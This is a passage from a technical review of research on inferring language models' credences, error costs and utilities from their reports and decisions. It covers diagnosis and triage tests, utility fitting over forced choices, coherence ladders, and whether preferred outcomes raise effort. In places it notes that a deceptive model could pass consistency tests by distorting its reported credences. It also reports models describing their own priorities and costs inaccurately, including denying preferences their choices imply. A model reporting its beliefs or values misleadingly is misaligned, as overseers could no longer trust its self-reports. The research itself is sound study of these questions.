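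Sufficiency alone is too easy to satisfy. An agent that reported random numbers and chose at random would pass, because its actions would carry no information about illness. The report must therefore also guide action, meaning that choices shift steadily as it rises. When the only options are to diagnose the disease or rule it out, the share of diagnoses should rise with the report. With a third option, deferring the decision, the share of deferrals may rise and then fall. To handle this, Yamin and colleagues let $d_a$ be the utility of action $a$ when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is healthy. If $q_a(p)$ is the share of cases with report $p$ in which the model takes action $a$, then

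$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

must rise with $p$ whenever the shares change. For example, let $d_a$ be 0 for ruling out the disease, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. If a model rules out 90 per cent of low-risk cases and defers the rest, the sum is 0.05. If it defers 60 per cent of middling cases and splits the others evenly, the sum is 0.5, so the rise in deferrals is no violation. The experimenter doesn't know the real values of $d_a$. The test looks for any set of values that makes the sum rise at every step, and the model fails only if there is none.

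Both conditions follow from a loose standard of rationality. A "perturbed utility maximiser" chooses the probabilities $\lambda_a$ of its actions to maximise

$$\sum_a \lambda_a\,EU(a) - C(\lambda),$$

where $C$ is a convex penalty, for instance on straying from a default policy. Random utility models, in which choices follow fixed utilities plus random noise, are a special case. The details of the patient enter the formula only through the agent's credence, so two patients with the same credence get the same mixture of actions, whether or not they are ill. Yamin and colleagues show that sufficiency also holds for agents that weight probabilities and losses as people do in prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice. Human-style risk aversion therefore can't excuse a failure.

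### What passing and failing can establish

Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse, though it requires a slightly wider class of penalties. If a model's reports are sufficient and guide action, some perturbed utility maximiser whose beliefs matched those reports would produce the same pattern of reports, truths and actions. So without assumptions about the model's utilities, no further test of the same data could show that the reports were not its beliefs.

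The theorem proves that such a decision-maker is possible, but the model may not be one. A model could, for example, square its credence before reporting it, so that it reports 0.5 as 0.25. Squaring preserves the order of the credences and loses no information, so the model would pass both tests. If it diagnoses the disease whenever its actual credence exceeds 0.5, it treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. But an observer who trusts the reports will see it diagnose the disease whenever its reported credence exceeds 0.25, and will conclude that it treats misses as three times as bad as false alarms. This is a version of the problem with Ada and Bruno, whose different credences and utilities produced the same choices. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

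Sufficiency can also fail without the model withholding anything, because reports are noisy. Suppose a model has a steady credence of 0.35 for one patient and 0.25 for another, but its reports vary enough that both sometimes come out at 0.3. Its decisions will then distinguish between patients with the same reported probability, and sufficiency will fail. Yamin and colleagues found noise on this scale in their experiments. When they repeated the same question, the standard deviation of the answers averaged about 0.1.

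### Results from four diagnosis tasks

Two of the tasks used data from real patients, one on structural heart disease and one on diabetes. The other two used probability models that a paediatric specialist had built for fever and for crying in infants. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. In the decision conversation, the model answered whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. An answer that it couldn't make a decision counted as deferring.

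Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of task and model. The test estimates the mutual information between action and illness given the report, which is zero if the action adds no information about illness beyond the report. Every confidence interval lay above zero, and recalibrating the reports did not change this. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues compared predictions of illness from the report alone with predictions from the report and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 at high effort and for DeepSeek-R1, 6 per cent for GPT-5 at minimal effort, and 15 per cent for Llama. Even for a strong model, how much information the report left out varied widely by task. For DeepSeek-R1, adding the action reduced the error by 22 per cent on heart disease but made the predictions slightly worse on crying.

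The models did better on the condition that choices should follow reports. In 9 of the 16 combinations, choices shifted in a consistent direction at every step from the lowest fifth of reports to the highest. Six more were compatible with a rise that had flat stretches, and only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition. Results were weakest on diabetes, where no model showed a clear rise throughout.

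The same models also failed a test that involved no decisions. Yamin and colleagues checked the law of total probability (also called the law of iterated expectation), as Potash did, but they varied a further fact about the patient instead of the kind of news source. The discrepancies were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and no language model was consistently the best. Models that passed the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. For example, a model's decisions may follow its reported probability of 0.3 that a patient is ill, even though its answers for each possible age group average 0.4. Its decisions would then support attributing to it a credence about this patient's illness, but not a whole probability distribution over the patient's characteristics.

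These tests show that choices vary with reports, but not whether anything like confidence produces the choices. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests this by intervening on models' activations. It first measured models' confidence in their answers, then let them decline to answer. Models abstained when their confidence fell below a threshold, and confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as the alternative explanations considered. Models abstained less often when a vector added to their activations boosted their confidence, and more often when their confidence was suppressed. This is better evidence that confidence guides decisions about whether to answer than any comparison of outputs could provide.

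### Inferring the costs of errors

If we accept a model's reports as its credences, its decisions reveal how it weighs different errors. An agent that wants to minimise expected cost should diagnose an illness when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false alarm}}}{c_{\text{false alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

A model that starts diagnosing at a probability of 0.2 behaves as though a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold determines only this ratio, because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

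Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, apply this idea to the same four tasks and models. They fit a random utility model with separate penalties for false alarms, misses and deferrals, in which an action becomes exponentially less likely as its expected penalty rises. They also ask each model what penalties it would use. The table gives the percentage of decisions that minimize the expected penalty under each set of penalties. For the last column, they added the probability that the model had reported in another conversation to the decision prompt and fitted the penalties again.

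| | Costs the model describes | Costs inferred from decisions | Costs inferred when the prompt includes the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24 | 82 | 87 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58 | 75 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 73 | 95 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55 | 61 | 85 |

The models described their own costs poorly, usually exaggerating how much worse a miss was than a false alarm. The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because they were chosen to fit the decisions. A high match can also occur without showing that the model weighed anything. In some settings, for example, the models almost always deferred, and a deferral cost near zero is enough to fit that behaviour.

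The last column shows that when the prompt stated a model's credence, the inferred costs changed substantially and the models deferred less. This is a problem because a model that already had a credence of 0.3 should not be affected by reading 0.3 in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues also found that the inferred costs changed when they supplied the true probability. They predicted how much each model's losses would fall if it adopted the true probability and kept its old costs. The predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When they also let the costs change to those inferred from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. So a prompt meant to correct only the model's beliefs also altered its apparent preferences.

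Instructions specifying which costs to use worked better, though unevenly. The inferred cost ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but they moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 at high effort and in 25 per cent at minimal effort. Predicted and actual reductions in loss had a correlation of 0.56 when the prediction assumed that the models fully adopted the requested costs, and 0.91 when it used the costs inferred afterwards. This suggests that these prompts mainly changed the models' costs rather than their credences.

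Some newer models follow such instructions much more closely. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,248 descriptions of patients who might need emergency care. They told the models how bad missing an emergency was relative to referring someone unnecessarily, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. The ratios inferred from the decisions of GPT-5.4, and of DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning switched on, stayed close to the requested ones across most of the range. The ratios for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes, and those for GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning barely changed.

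The triage experiments also show why it is useful to separate a model's credences from how it weighs errors. Earlier researchers had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly running on GPT-5-mini, recognised only 48 per cent of clear emergencies. Yet GPT-5-mini's reported probabilities ranked patients by urgency very well. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral increased the share of emergencies it caught by about half, without more unnecessary referrals. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from how the system weighed the two errors, but not all of it, because the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms. The inferred ratios between the weights also need care because most of the models were poorly calibrated, and a distortion in the reported probabilities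 would look like a difference in weights, as with the model that squares its credences.

### One inferred number behind sixteen answers

Because a single report is noisy, Smolin and Wilder infer a model's hidden degree of belief, $z$, from its answers to some questions about a case, then use $z$ to predict its answers to others. They allow for some randomness in every answer.

Nine models each answered 16 questions about 500 cases in each of three domains. They judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. In three of the questions, the models gave a probability, as a number, a range or a verbal rating such as "somewhat likely". In the other 13, they made decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the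 patient, and the rest came in matched sets of three. For example, a model might be told to screen anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of disease, told to treat a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. Someone maximising expected points or minimising expected loss would switch from no to yes at a probability of 20 per cent in all three.

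For each decision $j$, Smolin and Wilder assume that

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

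For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, where chance is 50, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case a second hidden number, or allowing more flexible curves, made almost no difference. For the strongest models, the predictions also remained accurate for a kind of instruction or a whole domain left out of the fitting, which is evidence against the idea that these models have a separate way of answering each type of question.

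The decisions alone can't fix the scale of $z$. If we square the odds for every case, so that a $z$ of 0.3 (odds of 3 to 7) becomes 0.16 (odds of 9 to 49), and halve every $\beta_j$, the predicted decisions stay the same. Smolin and Wilder therefore fix the scale by requiring the average reported probability for cases with a given $z$ to equal $z$. The resulting numbers are probabilities by stipulation, so the fit can't show that a model's credence is 0.3 rather than 0.16.

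The instructed thresholds provide a partial check on this choice. If a model told to act at 20 per cent switches at a $z$ of about 0.2, its reports and decisions are on the same scale. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compare in detail, came closest to matching the thresholds in this way. Weaker models switched at different points for equivalent instructions, and often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities. Something cruder, such as how alarming a description sounds, could also explain why a weak model's answers rise and fall together, but it would not easily explain why a strong model's answers match several numerical thresholds.

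That agreement supports the as-if claim more than the internal claim. Every question included an instruction to reason before answering, so a capable model could have worked out the probability from scratch each time, as in Potash's tests.

For the best models, the numerical report alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Once Smolin and Wilder took the inferred $z$ into account, capable models' decisions contained little further information about the truth. This is an easier test than the one on diagnosis tasks, because they inferred $z$ partly from the decisions being tested. Still, we would expect this result if sufficiency failed in the earlier tests largely because noise had removed information from each single report.

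Smolin and Wilder also tested how much a model's reported belief depends on the particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without asking for a number, then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability. Across 30 cases per domain, differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers to a case. Probability reports predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning, although reports that followed different reasoning still helped. A model's credence about a case therefore depends partly on its training and the case description, and partly on how it reasons in that conversation. Tests that elicit the report and the decision in separate conversations will count some of these differences as inconsistency, even if the model is consistent within each conversation.

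### Separating errors of belief from errors of decision

A model that chooses badly may have the wrong credence or may fail to act on the right one. When the true probability $p^*$ and the costs are known, Sun and colleagues divide the loss between these causes. Let $L(a,p^*)$ be the expected cost of action $a$, $a^*$ the best action, $\hat a$ the model's action and $a^{\hat p}$ the action that would be best if its reported probability were true. Then

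$$L(\hat a,p^*) - L(a^*,p^*) = \underbrace{L(a^{\hat p},p^*) - L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{belief loss}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*) - L(a^{\hat p},p^*)}_{\text{decision residual}}.$$

Suppose the penalty is 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a miss, so the model should act when the probability is above 0.3. The true probability is 0.4, but the model reports 0.2. The expected penalty is 1.8 for acting and 2.8 for not acting. If the model follows its report, it doesn't act, and it loses the difference of 1, all of which is belief loss. If it acts anyway, its loss is 0, the sum of a belief loss of 1 and a decision residual of −1. A negative residual means that the model chose better than it would have by following its report, as the model in the heart disease example did.

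Sun and colleagues tested models with tables of past cases. Among models that made no errors on the simplest tables, losses on harder tables came mainly from wrong beliefs. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had trouble making decisions even on the simplest tables. When told the probability, it chose the action the probability implied only 87 to 90 per cent of the time, but it did so reliably with medium reasoning effort.

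*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) splits the loss differently, judging the agent's choice against an estimate of its own belief. One part of the loss comes from choosing badly given that belief, and the other from not knowing the true state. If Ada has a 0.3 credence in rain and leaves her umbrella at home, she expects to lose 1.8 ($0.3 \times 6$) compared with someone who knew the weather. If she takes it, she expects to lose 2.8 ($0.7 \times 4$), of which 1.8 comes from her uncertainty and only 1 from choosing the worse option. A consistent agent can therefore have a large expected loss, so it would be unfair to count all of that loss as inconsistency.

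### Training models to decide coherently

Training can improve a model's decisions without improving its reports. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on tasks based on tables, hail forecasts and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the reported beliefs, but decisions made in separate conversations improved much less. Rewarding good decisions improved decisions but hardly changed the reports. When the model trained this way had to report a probability before deciding, much of the improvement in its decisions disappeared. Sun and colleagues suspect that it had learned a shortcut from evidence to action.

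This result bears on the selection theorems, according to which an agent can have low regret over a fine enough range of choices only if its decisions contain information about probabilities. Evidently, the decisions can contain this information even when it isn't available to the process that writes the report. Training on a mixture of belief and decision questions improved the answers to both, whether or not the two kinds of question were in the same conversation. Training the model to report a belief and then act on it worked best when the report was still in the context. The general pattern was similar in a Llama model.

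Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained small models to act on their own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs were accurate. They took 200 cases from 20 datasets, on subjects from finance to equipment failure, and presented each with five pairs of costs in eight framings, such as insurance, betting and trading. Before training, six models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters made two kinds of error. When asked for an immediate answer, they contradicted the probability stated in the same response in a quarter to a half of their decisions. They also shifted their probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain when the prompt mentioned payoffs. This second error directly violates the separation between credence and utility, because the cost of missing an illness is not evidence about whether the patient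 has it.

The training examples paired the probability the model had given before seeing any payoffs with the best action for that probability. Some examples also included a written calculation. After training with these calculations, the three strongest models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions in familiar framings. Training on immediate answers reduced the shift in beliefs to between 0.02 and 0.12.

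The two skills, applying costs and keeping beliefs stable, generalised differently. Models trained on immediate answers applied costs almost as well in new subject areas as in familiar ones, but in new kinds of framing they still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 per cent of decisions. Three of the models trained with calculations did worse on such framings than they had before training, when they were only told to reason step by step. Beliefs stayed nearly as stable in new framings as in familiar ones, but shifted two to three times as much in new subject areas. If the models had learned a general procedure for combining credences with utilities, we would expect it to carry over to both new framings and new subject areas.

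Yamin and colleagues also withheld one or both costs and put irrelevant sentences in their place. Without both costs there is no threshold, so a coherent agent should report its probability but decline to choose. When asked for an immediate answer, the untrained models correctly identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. Training raised this to 85 per cent for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93 per cent for the others. But when both costs were present, models trained this way made worse decisions than models trained only on complete problems. Five of the six models were most accurate when one trained version checked for missing costs and another made the decision.

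## Testing whether choices between outcomes fit a utility function

Researchers can infer from diagnoses how a model weighs a few errors in one kind of decision. A general utility function would place every outcome the model could have preferences about on a single scale. To look for one, researchers ask a model to choose between unrelated outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a fall in global poverty, and check whether one set of numbers fits all the choices.

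### From forced choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 one-sentence outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model had to answer with a single letter. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times, repeated it with the outcomes swapped, and combined the answers into a percentage for each pair.

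They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a kind of random utility model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome $x$ as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and assumes that the chooser picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

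where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the fraction is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and the formula predicts that the model will choose the better outcome 76 per cent of the time.

This prediction is more demanding than transitivity. Suppose a model chooses a holiday over a bicycle 76 per cent of the time, and a bicycle over a kayak 76 per cent of the time. With all variances equal to 1, the holiday's mean is 2 above the kayak's, so the model should choose the holiday over the kayak 92 per cent of the time. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the fit has only a mean and a variance for each outcome. It can therefore fail to match the choices, unlike a utility function defined from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of the pairs, concentrating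 on those whose fitted utilities were close, and tested the fit on choices they had held back.

As with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. But here the sizes of the gaps between utilities come from how often the model chooses one outcome over another, without any gambles. The model chooses the preferred outcome close to 100% of the time whether the gap is 5 or 50, so the size of a large gap has to be inferred from chains of comparisons between outcomes with closer utilities.

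### The choices of 23 models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, partly by measuring how often preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples, but the rate was below 1 per cent for the largest models. Larger models also had firmer preferences, and their fitted utilities more accurately predicted choices held back from the fitting. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and narrower sets of outcomes. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-back choices on average.

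Lotteries test whether the fitted gaps also work as utilities for decisions under risk. Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options, fitted their utilities from the model's choices, and compared these with the probability-weighted averages of the prizes' utilities. The average error was smaller in larger models, even for events whose probabilities the model had to supply itself. For example, a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be worth the weighted average of the individual Democratic candidates winning. For these events, the error correlated at −0.68 with models' scores on a test of general knowledge. The fitting procedure does not force this agreement, so it is evidence for expected utility. But some of the improvement may be because smaller models choose more erratically, which makes all their fitted utilities less accurate, including those of the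 lotteries.

In a related test, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or bad ending with some probability. For larger models, the utilities of the starting situations came closer to what the endings and their probabilities implied. The match was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

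The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which is far above chance if there are many options (guessing among ten paintings would succeed 10 per cent of the time). But both the forced choices and the open-ended questions concern imaginary situations, so the result mostly shows that two ways of asking give similar answers.

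Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the forced choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly on new pairs rose from 73 to 91 per cent. Its open-ended answers matched its highest-utility option 30 per cent of the time after training, compared with 37 per cent before. This would suggest that the forced choices and open-ended answers have a common source if the training had changed the utilities of the options in the open-ended questions. But learning an assembly's views may not have changed how the model ranks some of those options, such as paintings.

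A good fit also doesn't show whether a model's choices express preferences or judgements. A model asked which of two cities has more inhabitants would give answers with few cycles that fit a single scale, and larger models would do better. The utilities could similarly reflect what a model has learned about how desirable people consider each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resembled each other more closely, and suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. We would expect this if the models had learned a common body of opinion, but they could also have acquired similar preferences from the same text.

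### Order effects and forced answers

In close comparisons, models often choose a letter instead of an outcome. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models do this to express indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie, and not because they have no preferences to measure. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. When the sum was raised to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the sum was lowered to $1,000, it chose the car. Averaging the two orders turns a constant "A" into a 50 per cent preference for each outcome. Across many models, utilities fitted to averaged answers were much better at predicting choices left out of the fitting than utilities fitted without averaging.

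The improvement shows that averaging is good practice, but it doesn't establish that the models are indifferent. If being listed as A adds 1 to an outcome's utility, then, ignoring random noise, the model will answer "A" in both orders whenever the real gap in utility between the outcomes is less than 1. Averaging improves the fit in this case too, because it cancels the bonus, but it also turns many weak preferences into ties. Order effects are therefore compatible with a utility function, though they limit how finely the method can measure it.

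A more basic complaint is that the questions are artificial. Someone who thought it absurd to compare a kayak with global poverty would still have to choose one. The standard reply, which economists also give for experiments on people, is that a chooser with no preference will split its answers evenly, and a random utility model will correctly give the two outcomes equal mean utilities.

An even split can mean that the chooser values the outcomes equally or can't compare them. Slightly improving one outcome distinguishes the two cases. If a car is worth exactly $3,000 to GPT-4o, then GPT-4o should choose $3,100 over the car. If GPT-4o kept answering "A" for every sum from $2,000 to $8,000, the car would have no exact price, and the completeness axiom would fail. The published example covers only $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, so it can't show which case applies. A position bonus would also keep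 the answers constant over a range of sums, so a test with more closely spaced sums would have to remove that bonus first.

### Wording and deployment context

The utilities are fairly robust to superficial changes in the questions. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed them after long records of software work. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities remained highly correlated with the originals.

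Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether models choose differently when given different tasks. They had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a script for a video blog, and compared the results with the usual method of asking the question without a writing task. They used 50 outcomes, tested every pair and let the models reason before choosing. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The correlation is still high because the list includes outcomes as far apart as nuclear war and receiving a dollar, and their order is the same in every context. Rankings changed more for outcomes involving animals, human lives and the AI's own future than for major world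 events.

In a companion experiment, where models compared countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy, changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for changing the randomness of sampling. In the experiment on outcomes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least, so greater capability did not make choices more stable.

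The gaps between the utilities of outcomes changed more across contexts than the order of the outcomes did. Ratios of utilities are normally meaningless because the zero is arbitrary, so Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing the extremes of five noisy estimates exaggerates the variation, but the ratio still changed by an average factor of 1.55 from one context to another.

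This instability matters for the best-known result of *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b.$$

If $a$ is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their citizens is $e^{\Delta b/a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. Because the rate is exponential in $\Delta b$, modest changes in the model's choices can produce large changes in the rate. For example, $a = 0.5$ and $\Delta b = 1.15$ give a rate of 10. If the variances are 1, the model then chooses the favoured country only 79 per cent of the time when the numbers of people are equal. Reducing $\Delta b$ by 0.35 would halve the rate to 5, although a gap of 0.35 corresponds to only a 60 per cent preference.

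A model could also interpret the question as asking which news would be better to hear, because the question describes the options as "observations about the state of the world". News that a thousand patients in some country recovered from a terminal illness also implies that a thousand people there were ill. A preference between two such reports therefore doesn't necessarily show how the model values the lives themselves.

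A Reddit post may express its narrator's preferences while the Assistant's own stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user wants. On that reading, though, the utilities belong to a persona instead of the network, and one network can produce many personas. When Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians, the utilities of its Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez personas had a correlation of 0.98, but those of its Sanders and Donald Trump personas had a correlation of only 0.13. Asking the bare question isn't a more direct way to measure the network's own utilities either. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question's rankings differed from those in other contexts more than the rankings from any context except the Reddit post.

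### Strengthening one feature at a time

A utility function should also predict choices about outcomes that weren't in the original set. If a model prefers the recovery of an endangered species in one nature reserve to the opening of a museum, it should also prefer the species' recovery across a whole continent to the museum. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this kind of inference. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and weakened or strengthened one feature of each to make a ladder of seven versions, with the original in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, and people reviewed them. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the order of each ladder was clear, and 100 ladders remained.

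Each model compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order, with random sampling switched off. This gives 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's outcome over one statement as the outcome improved. A curve passes if it never falls. For example, a curve that dips from 0.50 at the fourth step to 0.45 at the fifth fails, even if it then rises to 0.90. The table shows the percentage of curves that passed for the six models tested both with and without reasoning.

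| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 59 |
| GLM-4.5 | 80 | 71 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 80 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models. Coherence did not increase with model size. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version in both columns, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, passed on 60 per cent of curves without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

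When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so 99 per cent of the time. The failures therefore don't come from disagreement about the ladders, and a clear dip in a curve is equivalent to a cycle. The model prefers continental recovery to recovery in one reserve, recovery in one reserve to the museum, and the museum to continental recovery. Mazeika and colleagues found few cycles partly because they drew outcomes at random from a varied list, where most are far apart. Outcomes on the ladders are close together, so small inconsistencies have a greater effect.

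The pass rate is a strict measure because a single dip fails a whole curve. If dips were independent and equally likely at all six steps, GPT-5.4's 41 per cent pass rate would correspond to a dip at only 14 per cent of steps. Most curves rose overall. A simple statistical model that used the step number to predict new choices ranked them correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent after the researchers shuffled the step numbers. Ajayi and colleagues defend the strict standard by arguing that a model whose preferences followed the ladder would never choose a better version less often.

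A more serious problem is that a flat curve also passes. A model that always chose the museum, however far the species recovered, would score perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate of all 16 configurations, but it also had the fewest curves with a statistically significant upward trend (58 per cent). The pre-trained GLM-4.5 Base passed only 10 per cent of the time, but 87 per cent of its curves had significant trends. Ajayi and colleagues measured its preferences from token probabilities, which can reveal a tiny dip that would not show up in twenty yes-or-no choices. The pass rates are therefore better evidence of local inconsistencies in models' choices than of which model has the most coherent values.

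The inconsistencies also varied by subject. With reasoning, the average pass rate rose from 68 to 89 per cent for outcomes about life and species, but only from 38 to 39 per cent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which would explain why reasoning helped so little on personal freedom. If so, a fitted utility would summarise a model's choices reasonably well only on subjects where people mostly agree.

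### The priorities models state

Researchers could avoid fitting a utility function to a model's choices if the model reported its priorities accurately. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared models' reported priorities with their choices. They asked models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two software packages, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety and efficacy. They also asked which attribute mattered most. They then estimated a weight for each attribute from the choices, which amounts to fitting a simple utility function that adds up the weighted ratings.

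The fitted weights predicted 80 per cent of choices on new problems. But the attribute a model named as decisive contributed most to the predicted choice only 61 per cent of the time. The rate was the same when, in a separate conversation, the model scored how decisive each attribute was. Some mismatches may be harmless, since a model that names safety isn't far wrong if efficacy contributed only slightly more. The models also weren't naming attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never said it was decisive.

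Mazeika and colleagues found a similar gap with national preferences. When asked directly, a model may deny that it values people from one country more than people from another, even though its forced choices imply that it does. This counts somewhat against the idea that the utilities merely record approved opinions. But the forced choices are also answers to a question about what the model prefers, and they have no consequences. To find out whether the utilities influence what a model does, researchers have to attach the outcomes to some other task.

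### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models, like people, work harder for things they want. They fitted seven models' utilities for policies and for saving different numbers of lives from various countries, religions and animal species. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each task, one version of the prompt named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and another named one from the bottom third. Three language models, which could not see the promised outcomes, judged which text was better.

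In other experiments, Zhou and Ackerman changed the prompt in ways unrelated to the model's fitted utilities. The table leaves out ties.

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version produced the better text (%) |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2 |
| Added request for maximum effort | 76.8 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5 |

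The result for preferred outcomes was indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant benefit. A plain request for effort produced a significant benefit in 25 of the 28. It also made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, while preferred outcomes made them less than 2 words longer.

The models could have written better texts for the preferred outcomes, so a limit on their ability does not explain the earlier result. Zhou and Ackerman compared these texts with those written under the ordinary prompt from the effort experiment. The texts for preferred outcomes won 48.6 per cent of the time, again no better than chance, whereas texts written when the models were asked to make an effort easily beat those from the same ordinary prompt.

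This check also answers an objection from expected utility theory. An agent choosing how much effort $e$ to make would maximise

$$P(\text{win}\mid e)\,u - c(e),$$

where $u$ is how much better the promised outcome is than nothing and $c(e)$ is the cost of effort. If effort costs nothing, the agent should do its best for any outcome it considers good. Saving the lives of people from a low-ranked country is still good, so equal quality in the two conditions would be no surprise. But such an agent would then have no effort left to add when asked, and the models did. If effort is costly, a higher $u$ should have produced better work. Larger gaps in fitted utility made no difference, however, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

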